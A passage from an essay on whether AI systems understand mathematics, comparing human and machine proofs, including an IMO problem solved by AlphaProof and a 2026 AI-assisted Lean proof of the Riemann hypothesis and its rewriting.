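A fair coin has entropy H = 1 and a fair four-sided die has H = 2, so they give different processes. A five-sided die that lands on one face half the time and on each of the others one time in eight also has entropy ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that two such processes are the same if their entropies are equal, so the two dice give the same process.

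Gangloff thinks that today's systems could not do most of this. His argument runs:

1. Current systems work mainly by recombining moves they have already learned and searching through the results.
2. A search needs a fixed idea of what kind of thing to look for.
3. The most important inventions in mathematics were new kinds of thing.

If so, some mathematics would be out of reach for these systems, however long they search. He illustrates the difference with a 2021 study of knots. A neural network found a strong relationship between two sets of measurements that people had already defined, one from algebra and one from geometry. Mathematicians then had to work out why the two were related and prove a theorem about the relationship.

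Gangloff calls the first premise a conjecture. He bases it on the observation that when AI systems have chosen for themselves what to look for, nearly all their well-known results have been examples or counterexamples. His paper came out in August, two months before OpenAI's 372 results. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among those, or 21 per cent, and most of the rest prove something general. These results show that AI systems can do more than find examples, but they don't refute Gangloff, because OpenAI had chosen the problems and a general proof may contain no new concept.

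He says he would lose his bet if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable. The strange recursive code in the Unique Games proof could be a candidate. By his rough test, a new concept is usually short and leads to further results, whereas a counterexample tends to be long and useful only once. The code wasn't easy to understand when it appeared, and it is too early to know whether anyone will reuse it.

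Few measurements bear on this argument. The models tested in SenseMath were poor at making up problems that have a shortcut, which is a simple form of posing questions. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had models play a philosophers' game in which one player finds a case that a definition gets wrong, another repairs the definition, and they repeat this. Mathematicians have improved many definitions in this way. People and models agreed to a significant degree about what counted as a good counterexample, though trained people sometimes disagreed with each other. Longer games produced longer definitions, but not necessarily better ones.

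It would be unfair to require a machine to invent good concepts before granting that it understands any mathematics. Most mathematicians never introduce a concept that others take up, and students can pass a course on group theory without being able to invent it. On the ability account, inventing good concepts is one of the abilities that go with deep understanding, but a system could lack it and still understand a great deal. Gangloff doesn't deny this. He objects to people who treat skill at proving theorems as a sign of skill at everything else.

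His claim is hard to test mainly because it can take decades to learn whether a concept is good. Runge's proposed measure might shorten the wait, because it would score a machine's definition by what another machine could prove using it. The measure could also be applied to mathematicians' definitions, most of which would probably make no difference to what the other machine could prove.

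## Whether one way of understanding can be ranked above another

Hardly any mathematician could match the range of problems that ProofCouncil solved for First Proof in October, yet many could explain a proof more clearly. On the ability account, both ProofCouncil and these mathematicians understand some mathematics, but we can't say which understands it better without deciding how much range and clarity each count.

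### Standards of comparison

When people say that one person understands some mathematics better than another, they may be applying any of several standards:

- Scope: how much mathematics she can deal with, and how varied it is.
- Reliability: how often she is right.
- Explanatory depth: how far she can say why something is true. The Gaussian integers explain why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, and the school algebra doesn't.
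- Economy: how little work and memory she needs. Someone who knows that norms multiply has one line to remember instead of four.
- Fruitfulness: how much new mathematics her way of thinking leads to. By this standard Galois did better than Abel on the equation of the fifth degree.
- Teachability: how easily others can learn it from her.

The level of understanding that people require also depends on the setting. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit. Her teacher may say that she understands why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer wouldn't be enough in a university astrophysics seminar, although the child understands no less than before.

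Tao's 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* gives an open-ended list of 21 things that mathematicians may mean by "good mathematics", from solving a major problem to teaching well. He writes that mathematical quality "lacks an obvious canonical total ordering", meaning there is no obvious way to rank all mathematics from worst to best. Mathematicians don't agree on how much each quality should count, and Tao thinks the answer should depend on the state of the field. One field may badly need solutions to its problems, while another needs a theory to organise its clutter of results.

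Researchers have started to compare people and AI systems on several standards at once. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares AI-written work with 58 human papers on the same problems. It scores them on six features, including how far they resolve the problem, how they set out their methods, what new questions they raise and how general they are. AI and human work differed on several features, and the overall pattern held when any one problem was left out, but there was no statistically precise difference in generality. The scores apply to the written work, which can be better or worse than its author's understanding.

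Some comparisons can be made without deciding how much weight each standard gets. If A does at least as well as B by every standard, and better by at least one, then A understands better whatever the weights. A final-year student usually understands mathematics better in this sense than she did in her first year. Such cases get rarer as the list of standards gets longer. If each standard were an independent coin toss, one side would win on all six about once in 32 comparisons, and on all 21 of Tao's about once in a million.

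In practice, the standards aren't independent. Tao observes that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other senses, and he tentatively conjectures that there may be a universal notion of quality. This fits much of the history of the subject. More recently, though, he has argued that AI speeds up solving problems much more than it speeds up explaining and absorbing the solutions, so it would be risky to assume that an AI system good by one standard is good by the rest.

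When each party wins by some standard, the result depends on the weights. In this invented example, A might be an AI system and B a mathematician:

| | Scope | Reliability | Teachability | Total | Total if teachability counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 29 |

A wins by one point if the three standards count equally, and B wins by five if teachability counts double. If teachability counts w times as much as each of the others, A gets 18 + 3w and B gets 11 + 9w, so they tie when w is 7/6. B therefore ranks first for anyone who gives teachability at least 20 per cent more weight than each of the other two standards.

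Counting the standards equally isn't neutral either. An examiner who marked teachability out of 20 instead of 10 would double both teachability scores and make B the winner, perhaps without noticing that she had made a choice. The first kind of comparison avoids this problem because it depends only on who does better by each standard, not on the size of the gap.

### Two solutions to an Olympiad problem

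Real differences between people and machines are harder to score than this. Venkatesh discusses a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that both he and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved. For which positive whole numbers a and b does the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stay the same once n is large enough? (The greatest common divisor, or gcd, of two numbers is the largest number that divides both.)

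If a and b are both 1, the two numbers are always 2, and so is their gcd. If a = 2 and b = 3, the numbers at n = 5 are 35 and 245, whose gcd is 35. At n = 6 they are 67 and 731, whose gcd is 1. The only case that works is a = b = 1.

AlphaProof's solution uses remainders on division by M = ab + 1. Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) gives a short proof of this kind, and IMOSLLean4's *IMO 2024 N4 (P2)*, part of a library of Olympiad solutions in Lean, shortens it further. No number greater than 1 divides both a and M, because it would also divide M − ab, which is 1. The same is true of b. By a standard theorem, there is then a number k such that aᵏ and bᵏ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by M. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then M is 7 and k can be 6, since 2⁶ = 9 × 7 + 1 and 3⁶ = 104 × 7 + 1.

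Suppose the gcd eventually settles at some number g. We can then choose a multiple n of k large enough that the gcd is g at both n − 1 and n.

1. At n − 1, multiply the first number by a. This gives a(aⁿ⁻¹ + b) = aⁿ + ab, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab. But 1 + ab is M, so the remainder is 0. Since M shares no factor with a, it must divide aⁿ⁻¹ + b. In the same way it divides bⁿ⁻¹ + a, and so M divides g.
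2. At n the gcd is still g, so M divides aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a. These leave the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a, so M divides both of those as well.
3. A positive number can't divide a smaller one, so ab + 1 is at most b + 1, which makes a equal to 1. By the same reasoning b is 1.

With a = 2 and b = 3, the first step shows that 7 divides the gcd at n = 5, which is 35. By the second step, 7 could divide the gcd at n = 6 only if it divided both 4 and 3, which it doesn't. The pattern repeats each time n increases by 6, so 7 divides the gcd at n = 5, 11, 17 and so on, but never at n = 6, 12, 18 and so on, and the gcd can't become constant.

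Venkatesh didn't start from ab + 1. When he sees a problem about whole numbers, he habitually picks a prime number p and works with remainders on division by p, or "modulo p". He asked when p divides both numbers, which happens when

aⁿ ≡ −b and bⁿ ≡ −a (modulo p),

where ≡ means that the two sides leave the same remainder. If the gcd settles, then these equations hold either for all large n or for none. He took logarithms, which exist in this kind of arithmetic too, and some algebra then suggested that there would be trouble if p divides ab + 1.

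He only outlines the rest, but the gaps are easy to fill. If p divides ab + 1, then ab ≡ −1, so 1/a ≡ −b and 1/b ≡ −a, which means n = −1 solves both equations. Powers modulo p repeat every p − 1 steps, so some large values of n solve them too, and therefore all large values do. But if aⁿ and aⁿ⁺¹ both leave the same remainder as −b, then a ≡ 1, and similarly b ≡ 1. So ab + 1 ≡ 2, and since p divides ab + 1, p must be 2.

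That makes ab + 1 a power of 2. If it were 4 or more, ab would leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so one of a and b would leave a remainder of 1 and the other 3. Then 4 would divide the gcd when n is odd but not when n is even. So ab + 1 is 2, and a and b are both 1.

### Why each method suits its user

AlphaProof's proof is shorter and deals with all the prime factors of ab + 1 at once, so it seems more economical. But Venkatesh's method is economical for him because he can use it on many problems, which leaves him fewer special tricks to remember. Arithmetic modulo a prime also lets him reuse what he learned at school, because he can divide as well as add and multiply. He couldn't always divide modulo 15, where 3 × 1 and 3 × 6 both leave a remainder of 3, but cancelling the 3s would give the false result 1 ≡ 6.

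The school habits can also lead to mistakes. Because powers modulo p repeat every p − 1 steps, taking logarithms turns an equation modulo p into one modulo p − 1, which usually isn't prime. In his first attempt, Venkatesh mixed up the two moduli and divided where he wasn't allowed to. He noticed only when he wrote the argument down for his essay.

Unlike a human mathematician, AlphaProof has no school algebra to rely on and does not need to save memory in the same way. It can generate millions of variants of a hard problem and learn from them before it solves the original, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Venkatesh asks "Who knows why?" about its choice of ab + 1, and suggests that it may in effect have tried many numbers to see which helped.

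AlphaProof's version is also much less teachable than the tidy proof above. As soon as it came out, Lean experts discussed it in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a forum thread that Eric Wieser started. Floris van Doorn noted that the proof begins with an induction on the number 12. Induction proves a statement for all whole numbers by proving it for the first and then showing that each case leads to the next. Here the whole solution is in the first case and the rest is trivial, so the induction does nothing. Kevin Lacker compared this to the Go program AlphaGo, which made pointless moves once it was winning. The proof is still valid despite its pointless steps, and validity was the criterion that mattered.

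AlphaProof's use of ab + 1 has limited significance by itself, because plenty of people took the same route. Chen wrote in 2024 that nobody seemed to know a solution that avoided both ab + 1 and its prime factors, and he explained that he chose it because n = −1 turns the two numbers into (ab + 1)/b and (ab + 1)/a. The proof in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2* also works modulo ab + 1. Part of the contrast is therefore between one number theorist's habits and another solver's.

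AlphaProof is also unusual because it learned largely by practising in Lean. The language models of 2026 learned from human mathematical writing and probably share more human concepts than AlphaProof does, although Moshkovitz's trouble with the Unique Games proof suggests that they don't always use concepts that specialists recognise.

### Equivalent mathematics that people think about differently

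Since ab + 1 is a product of primes, a number theorist can easily translate between the two solutions. Venkatesh argues that two pieces of mathematics can be equivalent and still be very different to think with. David Hilbert reportedly said that geometers must be able to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass", because the logic depends only on the axioms. Venkatesh replies that nobody would understand geometry in those words. He borrows Garrett Birkhoff's word "cryptomorphism" for translations between descriptions that people represent differently in their minds.

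One of his examples comes from linear algebra. Take the rule that sends the pair (x, y) to (2x + y, x + 2y). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so it stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. Mathematicians call 3 and 1 the rule's eigenvalues and write the rule as a table of numbers, or matrix:

A =
| 2 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |

Specialists in numerical computing often write such a matrix as a product QR, where Q is a rotation (or reflection) and R has zeros below its diagonal. They then multiply the two in the opposite order, RQ, and repeat the process with the result. When they start from A, the diagonal entries go from 2 and 2 to 2.8 and 1.2, then to about 2.98 and 1.02, and continue towards 3 and 1. This is the QR algorithm, one of the basic methods for finding eigenvalues.

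Pure mathematicians know an equivalent of the first step, the Gram–Schmidt theorem, which says how to turn any set of basic directions into perpendicular ones. But stated that way, the step gives no obvious reason to swap Q and R. Pure mathematicians didn't discover the algorithm, and very few of those Venkatesh asked knew it. His colleague Jack Poulson complained that pure mathematicians teach students to find eigenvalues by solving a polynomial equation. Poulson said that if someone gave him a polynomial to solve, he would turn it into a matrix and use the QR algorithm.

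So two groups can know equivalent theorems and find different next steps natural. If understanding is ability, they understand linear algebra differently, although neither is mistaken. It would be odd to insist that one version must be better overall, because the QR form is better for computing with ordinary decimal numbers, while the pure mathematician's version also covers other number systems, such as arithmetic modulo a prime.

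The quality of a description can also depend on the tools available. Heinrich Weber, who wrote about modular functions at the start of the twentieth century, often used three functions where number theorists now prefer a single one, called j. Using j is more elegant, but Weber's functions were easier to calculate with by hand. To find the value of one of them at √−11, he had to solve x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0. The corresponding equation for j includes the number 653,249,011,576,832. This difference hardly matters with a computer, but Heegner also used the relationships between Weber's functions to solve Gauss's problem. Venkatesh suggests that mathematicians may have dismissed Heegner's proof partly because Weber's style had gone out of fashion.

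### Concepts and computing power

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) explains why human mathematics has so many concepts. It treats solving a problem as a search through possible steps, and a concept as anything that changes the search. Some concepts only help the searcher choose between existing steps, like a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous, while others add new steps.

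For example, suppose two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? The missing corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of that colour remain and 32 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no. Counting colours settles the question with a single calculation, replacing an enormous search that would be hopeless for a person, because the failure of one arrangement gives almost no information about whether the next will work.

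Asvin G. thinks a concept is good if it yields more information for the same amount of searching. Good concepts also tend to work on many problems, break hard problems into parts that one can check separately, raise new questions, and connect fields that seemed unrelated. People can also teach each other a concept that has a name.

People need this help because their working memories are small and they can't reliably follow long chains of reasoning. "Human mathematics is concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak," Asvin G. writes. Something that computed better might prefer fewer concepts and longer searches. Appel and Haken used concepts to reduce the four-colour theorem to 1,482 configurations for a computer to check, and a simpler proof in 1997 needed 633. The number of cases left mathematicians dissatisfied with both proofs, though they are happy with a proof that has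 five. Someone who could keep 633 cases in mind at once might be satisfied with the 1997 proof.

Venkatesh similarly says that machines and concepts are substitutes for each other. He and a co-author once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but they wouldn't have built it if a machine could have worked out the sign.

The argument explains why different concepts might suit people and machines, but it doesn't show that a powerful machine could do without concepts. Suppose each step of a proof offers a hundred choices. A proof of ten steps then has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible paths. A searcher a million times faster can examine a million times as many paths in the same time, but this only lets it search proofs three steps longer, because 100³ is a million.

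AlphaProof's results show similar diminishing returns. On a set of Olympiad number theory problems, it solved 38.6 per cent with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With the equivalent of 500 days per problem on one chip, including the practice on variants, it solved 75.7 per cent. It used 360,000 times as much computing to solve about twice as many problems. Concepts can give better returns than extra computing. A fast enough computer could settle the ordinary chessboard by brute force, but counting colours also settles every larger board with an even number of squares on each side.

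A machine therefore has good reasons to use concepts, though perhaps not the ones that suit people. It may also have less need to name them, since every copy of a network already has whatever the original learned. Asvin G., writing before AI systems were proving deep theorems, thought they could not yet create a new concept in the middle of a problem. The strange code in the Unique Games proof makes that claim harder to defend, but the argument about people's weak computation doesn't depend on it.

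### Comparing whole mathematical practices

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, compare communities of mathematicians, human or artificial, instead of individual solvers. They distinguish four dimensions of what such communities do:

- Knowledge is the results that a community has, with the arguments and evidence for them. Mathematicians gained some when two organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
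- Understanding is a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together that is clear enough for someone to question it.
- Making sense is the slower work of fitting results into the rest of mathematics, which can change both. After Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered non-Euclidean geometry, mathematicians had to revise their idea of what geometry was.
- Figuring out is finding the language and concepts that make an inquiry possible. Robert Langlands did this in a seventeen-page letter to André Weil that mathematicians are still following up.

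Hadari and Koberda use "understanding" in a narrow sense, since most people would say Langlands's letter also showed how well he understood mathematics. They say the four dimensions are "not intended as a strict hierarchy", so a community that leads in one isn't automatically ahead overall. They think AI has so far shown much more promise in producing knowledge than in the other three dimensions, and cite a complaint about OpenAI's October release: "Where are the conjectures?" But they see no reason why AI should stop at producing knowledge.

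To describe a community's practice more exactly, they start from five components that the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed and add a sixth:

P = (L, S, R, Q, M, κ).

L is the community's language and concepts, S is the statements it accepts, R is its accepted ways of reasoning, and Q is the questions it thinks important. M is its views about standards and about what mathematics is for. The new component, κ (kappa), is the community's capacity to compute and think. It includes memory, time, how members reason and work together, and how well they form and keep abstractions. Even κ isn't a single number, so one community can have more memory while another is better at working together.

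A larger κ may change which concepts a community develops, but it doesn't change which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Hadari and Koberda call a concept a "resource-dependent attractor" if the chance that communities arrive at it depends heavily on κ. Arithmetic modulo a prime could be an example, if Venkatesh is right about why people like it.

Hadari and Koberda propose to find out by experiment. Researchers would set up many artificial communities, isolated from one another, give them a common goal and see which concepts they invent. Suppose 100 communities reach the goal, and a certain concept appears in 60, is absent from 20 and can't be clearly identified in the other 20. Leaving out the unclear cases, it appeared in 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. Hadari and Koberda would call the concept statistically contingent because it appeared in some communities but not all. They would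 also report the unclear cases, since leaving them out could bias the result.

Identifying a concept in another community requires a translation, and translations may be partial. Hadari and Koberda define one as a map τ from some of the first community's statements to statements of the second. It has to preserve what follows from what:

Γ ⊢₁ φ if and only if τ(Γ) ⊢₂ τ(φ).

This means that a statement φ follows from assumptions Γ by the first community's reasoning exactly when the translation of φ follows from the translation of Γ by the second's. There must also be a reverse translation that recovers the original statements or equivalents.

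The two solutions to the Olympiad problem provide a small example. A remainder of 7 on division by 15 translates into remainders of 1 on division by 3 and 2 on division by 5. No other remainder on division by 15 gives that pair, so the translation loses no information. Remainders on division by 4 can't be translated this way, because the only prime that divides 4 is 2, and the remainders 1 and 3 both become 1 on division by 2. Venkatesh therefore needed a separate argument modulo 4 after he had finished with the primes, whereas the proof modulo ab + 1 did not need one.

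Venkatesh found larger gaps when he tried to translate nine properties of the hypergeometric function, an infinite sum that Euler and Gauss studied, into two modern theories. In each theory, he couldn't see a natural way to derive three of the properties, and one property was among the three in both cases. As Hadari and Koberda point out, failing to find a translation doesn't prove that none exists. Even a perfect translation of the theorems might leave out how a community organises them, which examples it thinks about, and how much work each proof takes.

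Hadari and Koberda add that whoever makes the comparison also has their own language, ways of reasoning and standards, so there is no "absolute standpoint" from which to compare every way of organising mathematics. Greater intelligence might therefore not be enough to settle the ranking, because a very capable AI system would bring its own standards, as a panel of mathematicians would.

### Whether rankings are impossible or only relative

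Two things are incommensurable if there is no common scale on which to rank them, although each may be better in some respect. People often rank very different things, so the differences between human and machine understanding don't prove that the two are incommensurable. Someone choosing between a small flat near work and a large house far away, for example, may have no doubt which is better for her.

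The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two things can be compared. Suppose neither A nor B seems to understand mathematics better than the other. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement in A would put A ahead. But if A learned one more theorem, most people would still hesitate to rank A higher. So A and B weren't exactly equal, and perhaps no common scale applies. The test isn't conclusive, because people would also hesitate if there were a common scale but they were unsure how much weight to give each aspect of understanding.

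Ranking two ways of understanding is much easier once we say who needs the understanding and for what. In the invented example, A scores 9 for scope, 9 for reliability and 3 for teachability, while B scores 5, 6 and 9. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a lemma is true before she builds on it will hardly care about teachability, so she should ask A, but a lecturer planning a course should ask B because teachability matters more for that purpose.

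The scores can depend on who the user is, just as the weights can. A's 3 for teachability measures what people can learn from it. Another AI system might learn from A very easily, so for that user A might score 10 while B still scores 9. A would then win on all three standards, and no weights could put B ahead.

The task also affects how the scores should be combined. Adding them up makes sense only if a strength on one standard can make up for a weakness on another, which isn't always the case. Someone writing a textbook needs to cover the subject, get it right and be clear, and doing very well on two of these doesn't make up for doing badly on the third. If the lowest score decides, B wins by 5 to 3, even though the three standards count equally.

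A ranking that depends on the user and the task can still be a matter of fact. For example, a teacher can test whether an explanation enables a particular class to solve new problems by giving the class some. People who weight the standards differently can also agree on some rankings. If everyone thinks teachability should count at least half as much as each of the other standards, and no more than each of them, A ranks first for everyone. If some people would count it twice as much, there is no ranking that they all have to accept.

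Some standards also depend less on the user than others do. Hadari and Koberda stress that a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine produced it, so reliability is nearly the same for everyone. The same is true of part of explanatory depth. The proof with norms extends to numbers of the form a² + 2b² whoever reads it, although a reader who doesn't know the imaginary number i may get nothing from it. Economy and teachability depend much more on the reader's memory, training and tools.

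It seems best, then, to treat "AI systems understand mathematics better than people do" as an incomplete claim, like "lorries are better than bicycles". Rankings are possible once someone specifies the user and the task, and a few hold for every user. If an AI system had greater scope and reliability than any mathematician, and was at least as good by every other standard that people care about, including explaining proofs to people, any human user would have to rank its understanding first. Teachability is currently one of the main obstacles to that, but may not remain one. Hadari and Koberda report that some mathematicians already find chatbots sometimes explain papers better than the papers' authors do.

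## Whether people can learn what an AI system has understood

Since the summer of 2026, mathematicians have been finding out how much they can learn from AI systems' proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case so far, because when it appeared nobody could explain it in full, including the man who released it. The reason a proof is opaque matters, because people can shorten a proof that is too long or rewrite one that is badly written, but neither will help if its ideas are beyond them.

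### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For many values of s, this function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann found that its zeros, the values of s where the function equals zero, determine how far the primes deviate from their expected distribution. The zeros at −2, −4 and so on are easy to find. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have real part ½.

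A sum over the primes shows what this means in practice. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. With natural logarithms and γ ≈ 0.577, define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. If the hypothesis is true, then (G(y) − log 2π)/√y stays between about −0.046 and 0.046, however large y gets. For y = 10, the numbers that count are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, G(10) is about 1.861, and the quotient is 0.007. A zero with real part 0.6 would make G swing by amounts that grow like y⁰·⁶, and the quotient would eventually leave the band.

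On 20 November Alpöge released a four-page announcement and 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, but no written proof. Jay (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the code was seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file contained comments. The code also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Alpöge had steered the early work but had not yet mastered much of the mathematics that Claude used to finish it.

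The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that their checks correspond to four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier. All four concern whether the code really proves the hypothesis. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rest on 1,484,729 separate definitions and statements, and on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

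A proof can pass all of these tests without anyone learning an idea from it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Hadari and Koberda describe the situation similarly. On the day of the certificate, mathematicians could publicly explain why they accepted the theorem, but they still had to work out why the argument succeeds and where its ideas might lead.

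They did have an outline. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas that links each part of the argument to the code, divides it into three steps:

1. Arithmetic. Take the numbers from Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000. For values of Y as large as one likes, certain combinations of sums like G never rise much above √x anywhere in that range.
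2. Analysis. If some zero had a real part greater than ½, it would eventually push such a sum above that limit. So there is no such zero.
3. Reflection. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6. Since there are none to the right of ½, there are none to the left.

Anyone can follow the reflection step, and number theorists would recognise the kind of analysis in the step before it. The difficult part is the arithmetic, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", each turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. When x is a million, a chain has about a thousand lifts.

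### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof as soon as they had checked it. Jay reports that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code and that the rest built the tools for it, many of them new to Mathlib. Software deleted whatever the theorem didn't use, but this removed at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly everything in the proof had some use, even if a better-planned proof would not have needed it.

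A complete rewrite did far better. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two new editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000 lines with documentation and a reading guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, but the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

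*AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) assumes 100 characters a line and a reading speed of 1,000 characters a minute. At that speed, the original would take more than 13 working years to read, and the compact edition would take about 16 eight-hour days. Following the compact edition would take far longer, but a person could at least finish it.

The length of an ordinary written version is less clear. Alpöge had said that his was more than 250,000 pages long, and Jay scales this down to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the page count a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary. Scaling from that figure gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because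 a line of the compact edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

By the end of November there were several guides to the proof, though none was a complete written proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with AI systems from three companies. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. McBurnett also lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, which Claude drafted under his direction and which states exactly which steps it takes on trust. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne explained the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a Cambridge lecture theatre, which Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes as packed.

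### Length, exposition or ideas

The proof might have been opaque because it was too long, because nobody had written it up for people, or because it depended on ideas that people can't grasp. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If length was the problem, cutting the proof should help. If exposition was the problem, organising and explaining the proof should help, even if that makes it longer. If the ideas are beyond people, experts still wouldn't understand a short, well-organised version.

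The rewrite cut more than 99 per cent of the proof's lines in five days. This shows that the mathematics didn't require most of the length, which came from the way Claude and Alpöge had produced the proof.

But the shortest version isn't the best one to read. The edition meant for people is four times as long as the compact one because explanations take up space. Cutting a text can also make it harder to follow, as when the group axioms are reduced to a single law. So the rewrite also supports the exposition explanation.

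The rewrite is weaker evidence about whether the ideas are beyond people. Claude helped with it, so it doesn't show that any person understood the argument they were shortening. The mathematics used in the proof is better evidence. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. People created those subjects, and there are living specialists in each. If anything in the proof is beyond people, it would have to be the way Claude combined those subjects.

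But the breadth of the proof is itself a difficulty. If no mathematician knows all the subjects involved, the community might understand the proof even though none of its members does. Something similar is already true of the classification of finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its original proof, which runs to thousands of pages.

Failing to understand a proof within two weeks is very weak evidence that people never will. The evidence would be stronger if experts spent years studying a short, well-written account of the proof and could check every step, but still couldn't adapt the argument or say why it worked. No proof from 2026 has been around long enough to be tested this way.

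Two other results from the same day suggest that a proof's readability depends less on whether an AI system helped than on what people do before releasing it. Tao ranked the three proofs from most to least digested. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had used AI heavily to prove that an idealised fluid without friction can develop a singularity in finite time, but they published a proof that people could read. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof for a fluid with friction came next. They had built an approximate solution numerically and then shown that an exact one lies nearby. This strategy was broadly clear, but the proof still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though he noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

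A readable proof may also be wrong. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI, released a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis the same day. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

### The four-colour theorem

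In 1976, Appel and Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, the first famous proof that nobody could read through. Its plan is easy to explain. Suppose a map covers a globe, with exactly three countries meeting at each corner, and we give each country with d neighbours the number 6 − d. Euler's formula for polyhedra implies that these numbers always add up to 12. For example, the six faces of a cube have four neighbours each, and 6 × 2 = 12. Since the total is positive, some country must have a positive number, and so five neighbours or fewer.

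If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one. Kempe had shown correctly that it couldn't contain a country with four neighbours or fewer, because you could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours and then put the country back. His argument failed for five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of arrangements of countries. They showed the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them, and a computer verified that it couldn't contain any.

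In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, that accepting this result changes what a proof is. His argument was roughly this:

1. A proof, as mathematicians had understood the word, is something a person can survey, which means look over and check from beginning to end.
2. Nobody has surveyed the part of Appel and Haken's argument that the computer did.
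3. Mathematicians nevertheless accept that they proved the theorem.

So either mathematicians are mistaken or the concept of proof now includes something like an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that the concept had changed, and that the evidence for the theorem included evidence that computers are reliable.

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is a genius who gives many brilliant proofs. Later he starts announcing results without giving proofs that anyone can follow, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was similar in form, although we have better reasons to trust computers.

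The philosopher Paul Teller replied that being able to survey a proof is how people recognise one, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer gives mathematicians a new way to check proofs, as pencil and paper once did. Teller seems right about the concept of proof, because it would be odd for an argument to stop being a proof when it became slightly too long for anyone to read. But Tymoczko was right that people's reasons for believing a theorem proved with a computer include facts about machines.

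The Riemann proof resembles Simon's announcements less than it first appears to. Mathematicians accepted it by relying on kernels that people can read, rather than on Claude's record of being right. Those kernels would have rejected an invalid proof from anyone.

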